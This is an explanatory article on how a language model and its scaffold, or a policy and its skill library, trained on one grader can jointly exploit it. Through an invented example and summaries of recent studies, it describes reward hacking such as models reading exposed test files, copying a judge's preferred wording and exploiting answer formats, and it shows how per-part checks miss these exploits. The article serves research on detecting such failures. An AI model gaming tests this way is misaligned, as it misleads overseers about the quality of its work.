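# How two learning systems trained on one reward can exploit it together

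## How two learners can exploit one grader together

Joint exploitation is a failure in which two learning parts of one system, trained on the same reward, score highly together without doing the work that the score should measure. It extends reward hacking, which researchers have mostly studied in systems with one learning part, to systems with two. Such systems are now common. For example, developers tune a language model along with the software that runs it, or train one model to set exercises and another to solve them. The two parts can learn habits together that neither would have learned alone.

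A coding assistant, for example, consists of a language model and a *scaffold* (also called a harness), which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. Training can adjust the model's weights, and an automated search can edit the scaffold. Each is then a *learner*, meaning any part of a system that some process changes to raise a score, whether by updating weights, editing code or selecting among variants. The *grader* is the procedure outside the learners that turns behaviour into a number, the *score*. For a coding assistant, the grader is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check the output. In other systems, it may be a file of labels or a second language model acting as judge. *Task quality* is how good the work is by the standard the grader's designers had in mind. An *anchor* is information about task quality that neither learner can change, such as human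 labels or the result of running a program.

### Training on a score

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, the grader scores the result with a number, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a language model, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop of sampling answers from the current model, scoring them and updating the model. The grader therefore scores whatever the model currently tends to write, which late in training may look little like the answers the grader's designers tested it on.

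Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's score counts only relative to the others in its group. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, drew eight attempts at each of 16 tasks for every update.

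A single grading mistake can make training reinforce an answer it should suppress. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but the third should have scored 0.4. Training reinforces the third answer because its score is above the average of 0.5. With the correct score, it would fall below the new average of 0.45, and training would suppress it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes such reversals in training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one.

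### One learner and a fixed grader

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent finding "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Sometimes the reward is flawed, and the agent does something that the scoring rules allow but that doesn't serve their purpose. In other cases the rules are reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent skip the task. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

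The usual sign is an overoptimisation curve, in which the score keeps rising while task quality improves for a time and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurement of this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgments cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, then optimised a language model against those proxies while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

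When the optimiser kept the best of *n* sampled answers, the gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The coefficient α is the early rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, so quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then declines. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, *d*(α − β log *d*). Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. The size of the language model made little difference to the amount of overoptimisation.

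Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same test, whereas an over-optimised model has really become better at scoring well on the proxy, but the proxy no longer matches the goal. Testing the model on new tasks with the same grader may therefore not reveal the problem.

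Much newer models show the same pattern. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known defect in the grader by adding a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. A small model that initially scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, scored 47.4 after training without the bonus and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of defect and dataset, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to start sooner where the rewarded feature already accompanied good answers. A defect does no harm until the learner samples an answer that triggers it, so a partner that changes what the learner samples can affect whether and when hacking starts.

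Fan and Yoon found a similar divergence without planting anything. The training reward rose while the answers satisfied less of the rubric, according to a panel of three stronger judges. They also deleted the content that a criterion required from 1,000 answers, and the two training judges still gave 82.0% and 69.8% of the credit they had given before.

Some exploits don't follow this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt edit that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while precision at finding defects stayed the same. A grader that adds the same constant to every answer's score is also inaccurate, but it does no damage because it still ranks answers correctly. A grader's errors matter when optimisation leads to answers that it ranks wrongly.

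*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured hacking by coding agents as the gap between their scores on tests they could see and on hidden tests that combined the same features. Every frontier agent saturated the visible tests, but gaps remained, and they were larger for smaller models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that confirmed violations on agent benchmarks generally increased from one model release to the next, until they fell with GPT-6-Astra and Fable-5.1.

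### Who rewards whom

With two learners, the wiring of the rewards decides which failures are open to the pair.

The two learners may be trained on the same score. *CoTrace* (2026), a method for training a model and its scaffold to work in a computer terminal, maximises a single function J(θ, H), where θ is the model's weights and H is the scaffold. J is the expected rate at which a fixed verifier accepts the result. The method improves H with θ fixed, then θ with H fixed. Both learners are rewarded for any behaviour that raises J, including an exploit that needs both of them, and no update discourages such behaviour.

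Their rewards may instead be opposed, so that one learner gains exactly what the other loses. Collusion then cannot raise both rewards, which removes the most direct incentive for a joint exploit, but training can still go wrong. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that when the only equilibrium of such a game is a random mixture of moves, naive self-play (a system training against copies of itself) circles around it without reaching it. A learner can also become good at beating its particular opponent and little else, so its win rate depends on the pairing and is a poor measure of either learner's ability.

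In the remaining arrangement, one learner's output determines the other's reward. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), a rubric generator writes the criteria used to score a second model's answers. The second learner's output can also affect the first learner's reward. For example, a *proposer* writes training tasks for a *solver*, and the proposer's reward often depends on the *solve rate*, the fraction of the solver's attempts that the grader accepts.

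Garrido-Merchán analyses arrangements of this kind as leader-follower games, in which the leader commits to something, the follower trains against it, and the leader's payoff depends on the follower that results. If ψ stands for the leader's parameters, φ* for those the follower ends up with, and *u* for the leader's payoff, the leader's gradient has two parts:

d*u*/dψ = ∂*u*/∂ψ + (dφ*/dψ)ᵀ ∂*u*/∂φ

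The term ∂*u*/∂ψ is the direct effect of the leader's move. The other term is the indirect effect through what the follower learns, and it can be large. In one small game from Garrido-Merchán, the leader earns 2 when both sides move at once and 3.5 when it can commit beforehand. A proposer that gains in this way has learned to shape what its solver learns, which may or may not make the solver better.

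### Fixed graders and moving graders

Wahi separates adaptation to an unchanged grader from co-adaptation, in which people or programs also revise the grader in response to what the learners do. Gao and colleagues studied an unchanged grader, whose errors were already present before the optimiser reached them. Revising a grader can fix such errors or create new ones. It also changes the scale, so a score of 0.8 under this week's rubric is not equivalent to 0.8 under last week's, and a rising score may reflect better work or easier criteria.

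The effect of revising a rubric depends largely on what guides the revision. Fan and Yoon hold the rubric fixed during each stage of training, then use the model's recent answers to propose clearer wording. They accept a proposal only if it brings the judge closer to a set of reference judgments kept out of training and preserves the meaning of the original criteria. The reference judgments limit how far the rubric can drift. In *EvoRubrics*, the rubric generator trains together with the model it helps to score, so it is also a learner, and the grader is the judge that applies the criteria. How far the generator and model can drift together depends on the outside evidence that enters the generator's own reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that in this kind of loop, the model and evaluator often stabilise their shared blind spots.

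### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A coding assistant has a scaffold, which is either strict or lenient, and a model, which either is careful or takes a shortcut. The strict scaffold keeps the test files out of the model's reach, and the lenient one leaves them accessible. The careful model writes a working program, while the shortcut model tries only to make the tests pass. The scaffold and the model both learn from the same score, which comes from a fixed set of tests.

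| Scaffold | Model | Score | Task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Careful | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lenient | Careful | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Strict | Shortcut | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Lenient | Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.20 |

Suppose the learners take turns, and each switches only if that raises the score. If they start at strict-careful, neither will switch, because a lenient scaffold would lower the score to 0.65 and a shortcut model would lower it to 0.40. Neither will switch from lenient-shortcut either, because a strict scaffold would lower the score to 0.40 and a careful model would lower it to 0.65. Both pairs are *fixed points*, which are states that neither learner's update rule changes while the other learner stays the same.

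Now start from lenient-careful, at 0.65. If the scaffold updates first, it turns strict for a gain of 0.05, and the pair stays at strict-careful. If the model updates first, it takes the shortcut for a gain of 0.30, and the pair stays at lenient-shortcut. Nothing differs between the two histories except whose turn came first. (If both update at once, they jump to strict-shortcut, then back to lenient-careful, and go on alternating.)

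Lenient-shortcut is a *joint exploit*, a pair of behaviours that raises the score without raising task quality and that depends on both learners. In work on scaffolds, this failure is called "coupled co-evolutionary Goodhart". From strict-careful, adding leniency alone lowers the score by 0.05, and adding the shortcut alone lowers it by 0.30. Adding both raises the score by 0.25 but lowers quality by 0.50. Someone who tested each change separately would reject both and conclude that the system was safe.

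The general theory predates language models. Garrido-Merchán explains that in a game with one shared payoff, any player's improvement raises the payoff for all. If players with finitely many options take turns making improvements, they must eventually reach a point where no player can raise the payoff alone. The starting point helps determine where they stop, and the payoff there can fall short of the best available by any amount.

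Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, observed this in simple learners. Two players each chose between two risky actions and a safe one. They earned 10 if they chose the same risky action, 2 if they both chose the safe one, and a penalty if they chose different risky actions. When the penalty was 100, early random exploration made the risky actions look very bad, and the players almost always settled on the safe action. Claus and Boutilier proposed more optimistic exploration as a remedy.

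Their players' problem was a score that stayed too low. In the invented example, the worse outcome scores higher, so the same remedy would do harm. The better the pair becomes at finding the highest-scoring combination, the more reliably it ends at lenient-shortcut. A different approach is *decoupling*, meaning any change that stops one learner's errors from shaping the other's training. Freezing the scaffold at strict makes the model careful from either starting point, but freezing it at lenient makes the model take the shortcut every time.

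### What a swap test measures

A *swap test* replaces one learner with an independently trained, older or altered one and measures how far the score falls. The result depends on which learner the tester replaces. In the invented example, moving the shortcut model from the lenient scaffold to the strict one lowers the score by 0.55, from 0.95 to 0.40, while moving the careful model from strict to lenient lowers it by 0.05. If the tester keeps the scaffold and swaps the model instead, each pair loses 0.30, so the test no longer distinguishes them.

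A deeper difficulty is that the test measures dependence on a partner, which often involves no exploitation. In a minimal case from Garrido-Merchán, two players each send a symbol and score 1 if the symbols match. The players in one training run learn to always send 0, and those in another learn to always send 1. Both pairs score perfectly, but a pair made of one player from each run scores 0. Neither original pair has exploited anything, since matching was the whole task.

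*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) measured this kind of loss by re-pairing game players from separate but identical training runs, which team-game researchers call cross-play. In one simple game, the expected loss was 34.2% of reward. Two other games showed no such loss, presumably because they required no coordination.

Models also specialise to scaffolds. In *CoTrace*, training improved a model's results under the scaffold that had generated its training data and worsened them under mismatched ones. On two outside benchmarks, including the software repair benchmark SWE-bench Lite, the trained model had far fewer early execution faults in its own scaffold than in a foreign one, and far fewer runs ended without a proposed repair. No stage of training had optimised against those benchmarks, so the model had probably learned its own scaffold's working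 procedures. Bai and colleagues trained a small model through a single scaffold and then tested it in Claude Code, which it had not been trained on. It solved 5.79% of a benchmark of professional tasks, slightly below the 6.78% it solved before training. Training across 18 scaffolds raised the figure to 14.83%. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a language model's technical report, cites the same risk as a reason to train in many small scaffolds. Scaffolds can transfer between models better than models transfer between scaffolds. The scaffold that *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8% without further changes.

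A small loss doesn't prove honesty either. If the replacement scaffold comes from another run that also drifted to lenient, the shortcut model keeps its 0.95 and the test misses the exploit. The test also misses any exploit that one learner can carry out with any partner.

Only the last column of the table, task quality, distinguishes the exploit from the honest pair, and outside an invented example someone has to measure it with an anchor. Wahi points out that new tasks and new graders guard against different problems. New tasks scored by the old grader can reveal memorised answers but miss a shortcut that fools that grader on every task. A new grader can catch that shortcut, but it may accept memorised answers on the old tasks, and it may share the old grader's bias toward long or familiar-sounding prose.

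## A scaffold and its model's weights trained on the same score

The term "coupled co-evolutionary Goodhart" comes from Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*. Their system, which the company Hexo Labs published that May, improves an AI agent both by editing its scaffold and by training its model's weights, and one grader scores both kinds of change. They report large gains on three tasks, but warn in their limitations section that the method can produce pairs of scaffold and weights that look stronger than they are.

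### How SIA works

The agent being improved is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, running inside a scaffold. A second language model, the Meta-Agent, writes the first version of the scaffold from a description of the task. A third, the Feedback-Agent, runs the improvement loop. Both the Meta-Agent and the Feedback-Agent are Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the loop does not change them.

At each step the agent attempts the tasks in a sandbox while the system logs its *trajectory*, meaning every prompt, output, tool call and answer. The Feedback-Agent reads the scaffold's code, the trajectory and the scores, and looks for specific causes of failure. It then either rewrites the scaffold or trains the weights, but not both. If it trains the weights, it chooses which reinforcement learning algorithm to use. Training adjusts a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, and leaves the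 original weights unchanged. The grader, which Hebbar and colleagues call a verifier, stays the same throughout.

The design lets the Feedback-Agent alternate between editing the scaffold and training the weights. In each of the three reported tasks, however, it switched only once, editing the scaffold until the score stalled and then training the weights.

| Task | Measure (higher is better) | Initial scaffold | After scaffold edits | After weight training too | Best earlier result |
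|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | Accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| GPU kernel | 1500 ÷ runtime in microseconds | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| RNA denoising | Normalised score, maximum 1 | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

In LawBench, the task is to choose the correct criminal charge from 191 options, given a description of a Chinese court case. Scaffold edits built a conventional text classifier around the model, and weight training then made the model better at writing classification scripts. Scaffold edits barely sped up the kernel, a piece of GPU code used in predicting protein structures, while weight training cut its runtime from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. In the denoising task, the agent estimates gene counts that a laboratory method failed to record. The first checkpoint from weight training added two lines of code that round the estimates to non-negative whole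 numbers, which no scaffold version had done.

These scores differ in how well they measure task quality. Runtime is close to what a user of the kernel wants, if the output is correct. The 70.1% accuracy on LawBench may not show how the agent would do on new cases. The benchmark has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases, but Hebbar and colleagues describe each training attempt as a script that the system ran on the test split. If so, the reward came from the same 913 cases as the reported accuracy. The rounding step may well improve the data, since real gene counts are whole numbers, or it may only improve the score on the one measure that the paper reports. A scaffold could also contain the same two lines, so the step is weak evidence that weight training reaches solutions that scaffold edits can't.

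The table covers three of the four combinations of scaffold (initial or final) and weights (original or trained). It omits the trained weights in the initial scaffold, which would be a swap test. There is also no run that trains the weights under the initial scaffold from the start, so we can't tell how much the scaffold stage contributed to the final scores. For the kernel, it may have contributed very little.

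### The warning

Hebbar and colleagues argue that scaffold search finds scaffolds the current model can easily exploit, while the weights train on attempts made through a scaffold that will later change. They expect the process to settle at a Nash equilibrium, a pairing of scaffold and weights in which neither can raise the score by changing alone. They write that the two optimisers are "blind to each other's update history", and that the resulting pair can score well on the training grader but break if either part changes.

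The blindness matters less than this wording suggests. SIA's Feedback-Agent chooses both kinds of update and reads trajectories from the current scaffold and weights, so it sees what the weights do now, though not how they came to do it. Knowing that history wouldn't remove a joint exploit, because each learner in the earlier strict and lenient example only had to respond to its partner's current behavior.

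The reported runs also probably did not reach an equilibrium. Scaffold search ended before weight training began, so the final scaffold may no longer be the best one for the trained model. *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) points out that the best scaffold can change whenever the model does, because training alters how the model recovers from errors, which tools help it and when it stops.

The claim about fragility is a prediction that SIA's experiments don't test. Other researchers have since measured fragility in a policy trained with a skill library, as the next section describes. Being a Nash equilibrium doesn't by itself make a pair fragile. The highest-scoring pair is also a Nash equilibrium, since no change of any kind can raise its score, and it can be just as fragile.

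### Is this one optimiser with more to adjust?

A sceptic can object that two learners with an identical reward are a single optimiser with more parameters. The usual notation supports this. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another method that alternates between weights and scaffold, maximises a single function J(θ, *h*) of weights and scaffold, as *CoTrace* does, and nothing in J requires treating θ and *h* as separate agents. An engineer could equally divide a neural network at its tenth layer and call the halves two learners, without anyone expecting a new form of Goodhart's law. On this view, adding the scaffold gives the optimiser more ways to exploit the grader, including some that need both parts, and the remedy is the usual one of a better grader.

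The objection is right about which exploits exist. How the parameters are divided doesn't change which pairs of scaffold and weights score high while doing the task poorly, or which pair scores highest.

One reply is that alternating updates can stop in different places from a joint search. This can happen because scaffold edits are discrete. A search proposes an edit, measures the score with the current weights and keeps or drops the edit, so the pair can get stuck even when changing the scaffold and weights together would raise the score. If both learners instead followed the gradient of a smooth J, they would stop only where ∂J/∂θ and ∂J/∂*h* are both zero, which is also where a single optimiser following the gradient would stop.

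Experiments by Kim and colleagues confirm that the schedule matters. Using small models and the same budget for each schedule, they either trained the weights fully and then searched for a scaffold, or alternated between the two in small steps. Alternating gave accuracy 5.32 points higher in question answering and 9.16 points higher in mathematics. In mathematics, scaffold search barely helped the original model but began to work after a small weight update. These figures are based on the best test accuracy each run reached, which somewhat inflates the results for both schedules. Kim and colleagues also warn that each phase should stop before it over-optimises against whichever part is frozen.

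Updating the two parts separately can protect a system as well as endanger it, so the reply doesn't always support SIA's warning. In the strict and lenient example, a search that could change both parts at once would go straight to the exploit from any starting point, while alternating updates that start from the honest pair stay at that pair.

The other reply concerns oversight. Suppose training changes the weights from θ to θ′ and the scaffold from *h* to *h*′. The total change in score is then

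J(θ′, *h*′) − J(θ, *h*) = [J(θ′, *h*) − J(θ, *h*)] + [J(θ, *h*′) − J(θ, *h*)] + *I*

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights with the old scaffold, and the second is the effect of the new scaffold with the old weights. *I* is the interaction, the part of the change that appears only when both are new. Testing each new component with the old version of the other measures the two brackets but misses *I*, the source of a joint exploit's score.

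Such tests would block some routes to an exploit but could miss others. In the strict and lenient example, a rule that rejects harmful changes blocks both halves of the exploit. But an exploit can get through if its first step is harmless when reviewed. For example, a scaffold edit might fix a file-handling bug and accidentally make the test files readable. The current model never opens those files, so a reviewer sees better scores and better work, and approves the edit. During later weight training, the model learns to open the files. The score rises again, and nobody has a reason to re-examine the scaffold.

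The reviewer was right at the time, but the approval went out of date when the weights changed. Catching the exploit requires measuring the task quality of the current scaffold and weights together after each update to either one. Someone who did that wouldn't need to think of the system as two learners, but the description is useful because it explains why a check on one part doesn't stay valid while the other is still training.

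### HarnessX and an exploit that raised the score

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) updates both learners in every round from a shared buffer of attempts. The agent attempts the tasks, a fixed grader scores the attempts, and the system adds them to the buffer, which holds the last few rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the buffer and proposes a scaffold edit, while GRPO trains the model on the same attempts. Neither update takes account of the other until the next round, so "blind" fits this loop better than it fits SIA's.

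In this system, GRPO compares attempts made under different versions of the scaffold, so training reinforces what the model did under whichever versions scored best. This is useful when a version scores well because it has a better search tool. But if a version scored well because it exposed a weakness in the grader, the model would learn to use that weakness.

With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, training both the scaffold and the weights raised the peak success rate over evolving the scaffold alone, from 37.4% to 41.7% on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and several steps of work, and from 49.0% to 54.0% on WebShop, a simulated online store. In the final round, the advantage was 3.4 points on GAIA and 4.0 on WebShop. Each set has about 100 tasks, so the peak gains amount to four or five tasks. *HarnessX* also includes no run that trains only the weights, and it reports results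 on the same tasks used for training.

These co-training runs measured only performance, but a separate experiment with frozen weights did find an exploit. In the tenth round on GAIA, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the system accepted an edit that combined a new tool with changes to the prompt and configuration. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.6%. Analysis of the trajectories in the next round showed that the tool had fixed retrieval for most of the newly solved tasks, but some had passed because the agent exploited regularities in the answer format that the grader accepted. The system then restricted the tool to tasks where a second retrieval method could confirm its output. This was not a joint exploit, since only the scaffold was learning, but it shows that a single edit can introduce both a real improvement and an exploit, and that the higher score can hide the exploit.

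The edit had passed an acceptance rule, or *gate*, that rejects any edit that breaks a previously solved task. A task counts as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, so the rule is insensitive to gradual damage. If the chance of success on one attempt falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance that at least one of two succeeds falls only from 0.99 to 0.84. On a set of telephone-support tasks, the system accepted five similar reminders to the agent in five consecutive rounds. A sixth reminder then conflicted with the earlier ones and lowered the success rate from 94.7% to 80.7%. So individually acceptable changes can combine badly even within one learner.

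### Testing each scaffold edit on the current model

*VACE* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a validation check to the alternating loop. Each round trains Qwen3.5-9B under the current scaffold and uses the failed attempts to propose one edit to that scaffold. The newly trained model then attempts the same validation tasks under both the current and edited scaffolds. The system adopts the edit only if it raises the validation score.

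Of 44 proposals, each made in response to observed failures, 25 raised the score, 2 left it unchanged and 17 lowered it. One would have cut accuracy from 60.37% to 49.06%. *VERSE* (2026), which presents a later method for improving scaffolds, gives another reason to test changes. It first let an existing scaffold optimiser, Meta-Harness, edit its own scaffold too. The optimiser wrote untested lessons there, and no later round beat the initial scaffold on validation.

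Qi and colleagues also compared schedules, using the same training methods in each. OfficeQA tests answers drawn from documents, and AutomationBench tests office workflows and gives partial credit.

| Schedule | OfficeQA | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.11% | 50.26% |
| Scaffold only | 35.28% | 61.62% |
| Weights only | 38.83% | 66.10% |
| Scaffold first, then weights (as in SIA) | 40.67% | 65.35% |
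| Alternating, no gate (as in WHALE) | 40.67% | 68.25% |
| Alternating, with gate (VACE) | 45.26% | 75.19% |

The table includes the weights-only run that SIA lacks. On AutomationBench, improving the scaffold first and then training the weights, as SIA does, did slightly worse than training the weights alone. This comparison reimplements SIA's schedule on a much smaller model, so it doesn't overturn SIA's own results, but it shows why the missing run matters. The table is also relevant to the single-optimiser objection, since the last three schedules used the same reward and tools but produced different results. However, Qi and colleagues trained only one agent per schedule, and their three test evaluations repeat the same agent, so some of the differences may be luck.

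The gate has its own overfitting problem. On OfficeQA, the selected pair scored 60.37% on validation but 45.26% on the test. The untrained agent had scored 30.28% on validation and 32.11% on the test, so the test questions weren't noticeably harder. The likely cause is that the same 53 validation questions were used to judge 12 edits and then to pick the best checkpoint, which favours pairs that scored well on those questions by chance. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also suggest testing model checkpoints with scaffold versions from other rounds, which would be a swap test, but they don't run one.

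VACE's gate uses the same grader as training, so it can reject an edit that lowers the score but not one that raises it through an exploit. The gate also checks only scaffold edits, and the system keeps every weight update. In the readable test files example, the edit would pass, and nothing would check the weight updates that later taught the model to open the files. The study measured performance and didn't look for exploitation.

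In *Co-Harness*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter condition, that an edit must fix the failure it targets without making held-out behaviour worse. They note that their loop works only if the model becomes stronger and not "merely dependent on a fragile scaffold". Their main results are accuracies on mathematics problems, which can't distinguish a stronger model from a dependent one.

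*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct attempt to find what the grader misses. Its agent handles customer-service conversations under a written policy, and the grader checks only the final database and whether the agent gave the customer the required information. A scaffold rule that skips a required confirmation can therefore raise the reward while breaking the policy. Before testing any new rule, the system prompts the base model twice to find a conversation in which following the rule would violate the policy, and blocks the rule if both reviews find one.

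The reviews blocked 30 of 220 proposed edits. For 21 of these, at least one review found that the rule forbade something the policy allows, so most of what the reviews caught was careless generalisation rather than reward hacking. The reviewer is the same 12-billion-parameter model that wrote the rules, so it may miss the same problems it missed when writing them. It also reviews only the rules and not the weights, so a model could still learn through training to skip the confirmation.

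Both the rules and the weights must also pass a check on 200 validation tasks per domain, with thresholds that allow for random variation between conversations. Validation gains in this study were within 2.1 points of gains on the official test tasks, a much smaller gap than in VACE.

Zhang and colleagues also ran all four combinations of old and new rules with old and new weights. On airline tasks that the original agent had never solved, the new rules alone reached 27% success and the new weights alone 5%. On tasks it had always solved, the new weights were more reliable, succeeding 95–99% of the time across the two domains, compared with 87–93% for the new rules. Without the rules, the trained model barely improved at calculating airline fees and prices. It relied on its scaffold for those facts, which ordinary specialisation explains without an exploit.

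### Rewarding a scaffold for what it adds

*MedicalRSI* (Wang, Palangi and colleagues, 2026) changes the scaffold's reward as well as its tests. One model plays two roles in a simulated hospital records system. As Solver, it does tasks such as checking a patient's potassium level and ordering a repeat test. As Improver, it reads the Solver's failures and writes a short procedure or database tool for that type of task. The Solver is rewarded for completing the task.

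The Improver's reward is the Solver's score with the new scaffold minus its score with the basic one, averaged over the tasks, with a small penalty for excessive length. The reward therefore rises when the new scaffold fixes a failure and falls when it breaks a success. When some patients need an order and others don't, the two groups count equally. Otherwise, a scaffold with instructions never to place orders could score well if most patients needed none.

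Subtracting the baseline score has little effect on training. The Improver writes several candidate scaffolds for each type of task, and training compares each candidate with the group's average. All the candidates share the same baseline, so it cancels, and training reinforces whichever scaffold gives the Solver its highest score. The baseline matters when the system decides whether to store a first scaffold for a type of task, because the gain over it must be positive in two separate sets of attempts. But the two roles in effect learn from one grader's scores on the same attempts, so the reward gives no protection against an exploit that the grader accepts.

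It does help to identify bad scaffolds. In a preliminary experiment, 29% of the scaffolds written in the first five rounds made the agent worse than having none, and this fell to 16% in the last five. On the main benchmark, the original agent solved 36.9% of tasks. Training only the Improver raised this to 61.2%, training only the Solver to 62.8%, and training both to 85.1%. On task types held out from training, the full system solved 66.1% and the original agent 20.0%. When the Improver wrote scaffolds for the test tasks, it had access to whether attempts at those tasks had succeeded. Writing the scaffolds from training tasks instead changed each method's overall result by at most 1.2 points.

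Wang and colleagues then paired scaffolds and Solvers from different rounds, which makes it possible to calculate the interaction *I*. For Qwen3.5-9B, replacing only the first-round scaffold with the latest one added 10.1 points, and replacing only the first-round Solver with the latest one added 7.4. Replacing both added 23.6, so *I* was 6.1 points. For Gemma-4-E4B, the separate gains were 16.0 and 9.8 points and the joint gain was 25.9, so *I* was only 0.1.

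A pair whose score came mainly from a joint exploit would show the reverse, with little gain from either part alone and a large gain from both. The 6.1 points could also have arisen without an exploit, because the Improver writes each scaffold for the Solver of its own round. The results only moderately support SIA's prediction of fragility. Restoring the first-round scaffold lowered the final Qwen pair's score by 16.2 points, and restoring the first-round Solver lowered it by 13.5, but both mixed pairs still scored higher than the pair that training started from.

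The trained Improver also wrote scaffolds for seven other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and raised their scores by 16.8 to 32.3 points. An exploit that relied on the Improver's own Solver would be unlikely to transfer so well, but one that relied on a weakness in the grader would transfer if any model could use it. These experiments can't rule out the second kind because they measured performance with the same kind of grading used for the training reward.

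## A skill library and the policy that learns with it

In *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SIA's prediction of fragility on agents that learn together with a library of written advice. They held each trained model fixed, rewrote its library and measured how far the model's success rate fell.

### Skill banks and the test for new skills

A *skill* is a short set of written instructions for an agent to follow in a recurring situation. A *skill bank* is a collection of skills, and the *policy* is the model that reads the relevant ones and acts. The bank is part of the scaffold, and both the bank and the policy are learners.

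*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Each skill has a name, a principle and a note on when to apply it. One skill for ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, is to pick up any needed object as soon as it is within reach. The system puts its general skills into every prompt, along with up to six specialised ones chosen for their similarity to the task. GRPO trains the policy on attempts made with these skills in the prompt. From time to time, a stronger model reads the failed attempts and writes new skills. Over one training run, the library grew from 55 skills to 100.

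Some systems test a revision to the skill bank before adopting it. *ReSkill* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the policy attempt each task several times, sometimes with the current bank and sometimes with a proposed one. Every five training steps, the system keeps the new bank only if its estimated success rate is higher. When the system adopted every proposal untested, success on ALFWorld fell from 89.8% to 62.7%, below the 75.3% reached by training without skills.

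*Evolving-RL* (Fan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also trains the skill writer. One model both writes skills and solves tasks with them, and the reward for a skill is the average success on a set of related tasks attempted with it.

Feng and colleagues argue that such methods share a rule they call cooperative acceptance, which keeps a revision only if it helps the current policy. SkillRL fits the rule loosely. Feng and colleagues list it as checking new skills against sampled attempts, but in the procedure Xia and colleagues describe, the system adds new skills to the bank without that check.

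### Fragility and the two propositions

Let J(θ, S) be the success rate of policy θ with bank S, and let θ\* and S\* be the policy and bank that training delivers. B(S) is a family of banks made by rewriting the text of the skills in S. It keeps the same set of skills and the fields that the system uses to retrieve them. S itself belongs to the family, and the empty bank doesn't. Fragility is the largest loss that any of these rewrites can cause:

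Φ(θ, S) = J(θ, S) − min J(θ, S′), taking the minimum over all S′ in B(S)

Proposition 1 is that no bank in B(S\*) gives the delivered policy a higher success rate than S\* does. It assumes that in each round the system keeps whichever candidate bank gives the current policy its highest success rate, and that the candidates in the final round include every bank in B(S\*).

No rewrite can be better than S\*, because S\* is the best bank in a set that contains every rewrite. This result gives the direction of the change but not its size, so fragility could be zero if every rewrite worked as well as S\*.

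Real systems don't come close to meeting the assumption about candidates. ReSkill compares one new bank with one old bank, and nobody tries every possible rewording. The proposition therefore suggests that real pairs might be at such a peak, but experiments are needed to establish whether they are.

Proposition 2 concerns the training objective. For any probability distribution P over rewritten banks,

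average of J(θ, S) over P = J(θ, S\*) − average of [J(θ, S\*) − J(θ, S)] over P

This is an identity, since the right-hand side only adds and subtracts J(θ, S\*), but it shows what training leaves out. If P puts all its weight on the delivered bank, the last term is zero whatever the policy does with other banks, so the objective doesn't favour a policy that still performs well when the bank is rewritten. Two policies can therefore be equally successful with S\* but differ greatly in fragility.

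A small mathematical model shows how accuracy and fragility could rise together. A classifier guesses a yes-or-no label from two noisy signals, one carried by a skill's meaning and the other by its exact wording. Let *a* and *b* be the strengths of these signals, measured as squared signal-to-noise ratios. If the classifier weights the signals optimally for the original text, its accuracy is F(√(*a* + *b*)) on that text and F(*a*/√(*a* + *b*)) after a rewording destroys the second signal, where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Cooperative acceptance favours revisions that increase *b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* rises from 0 to 3, accuracy rises from 84% to 98% on the original text but falls from 84% to 69% after rewording.

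### Testing checkpoints against a fixed bank

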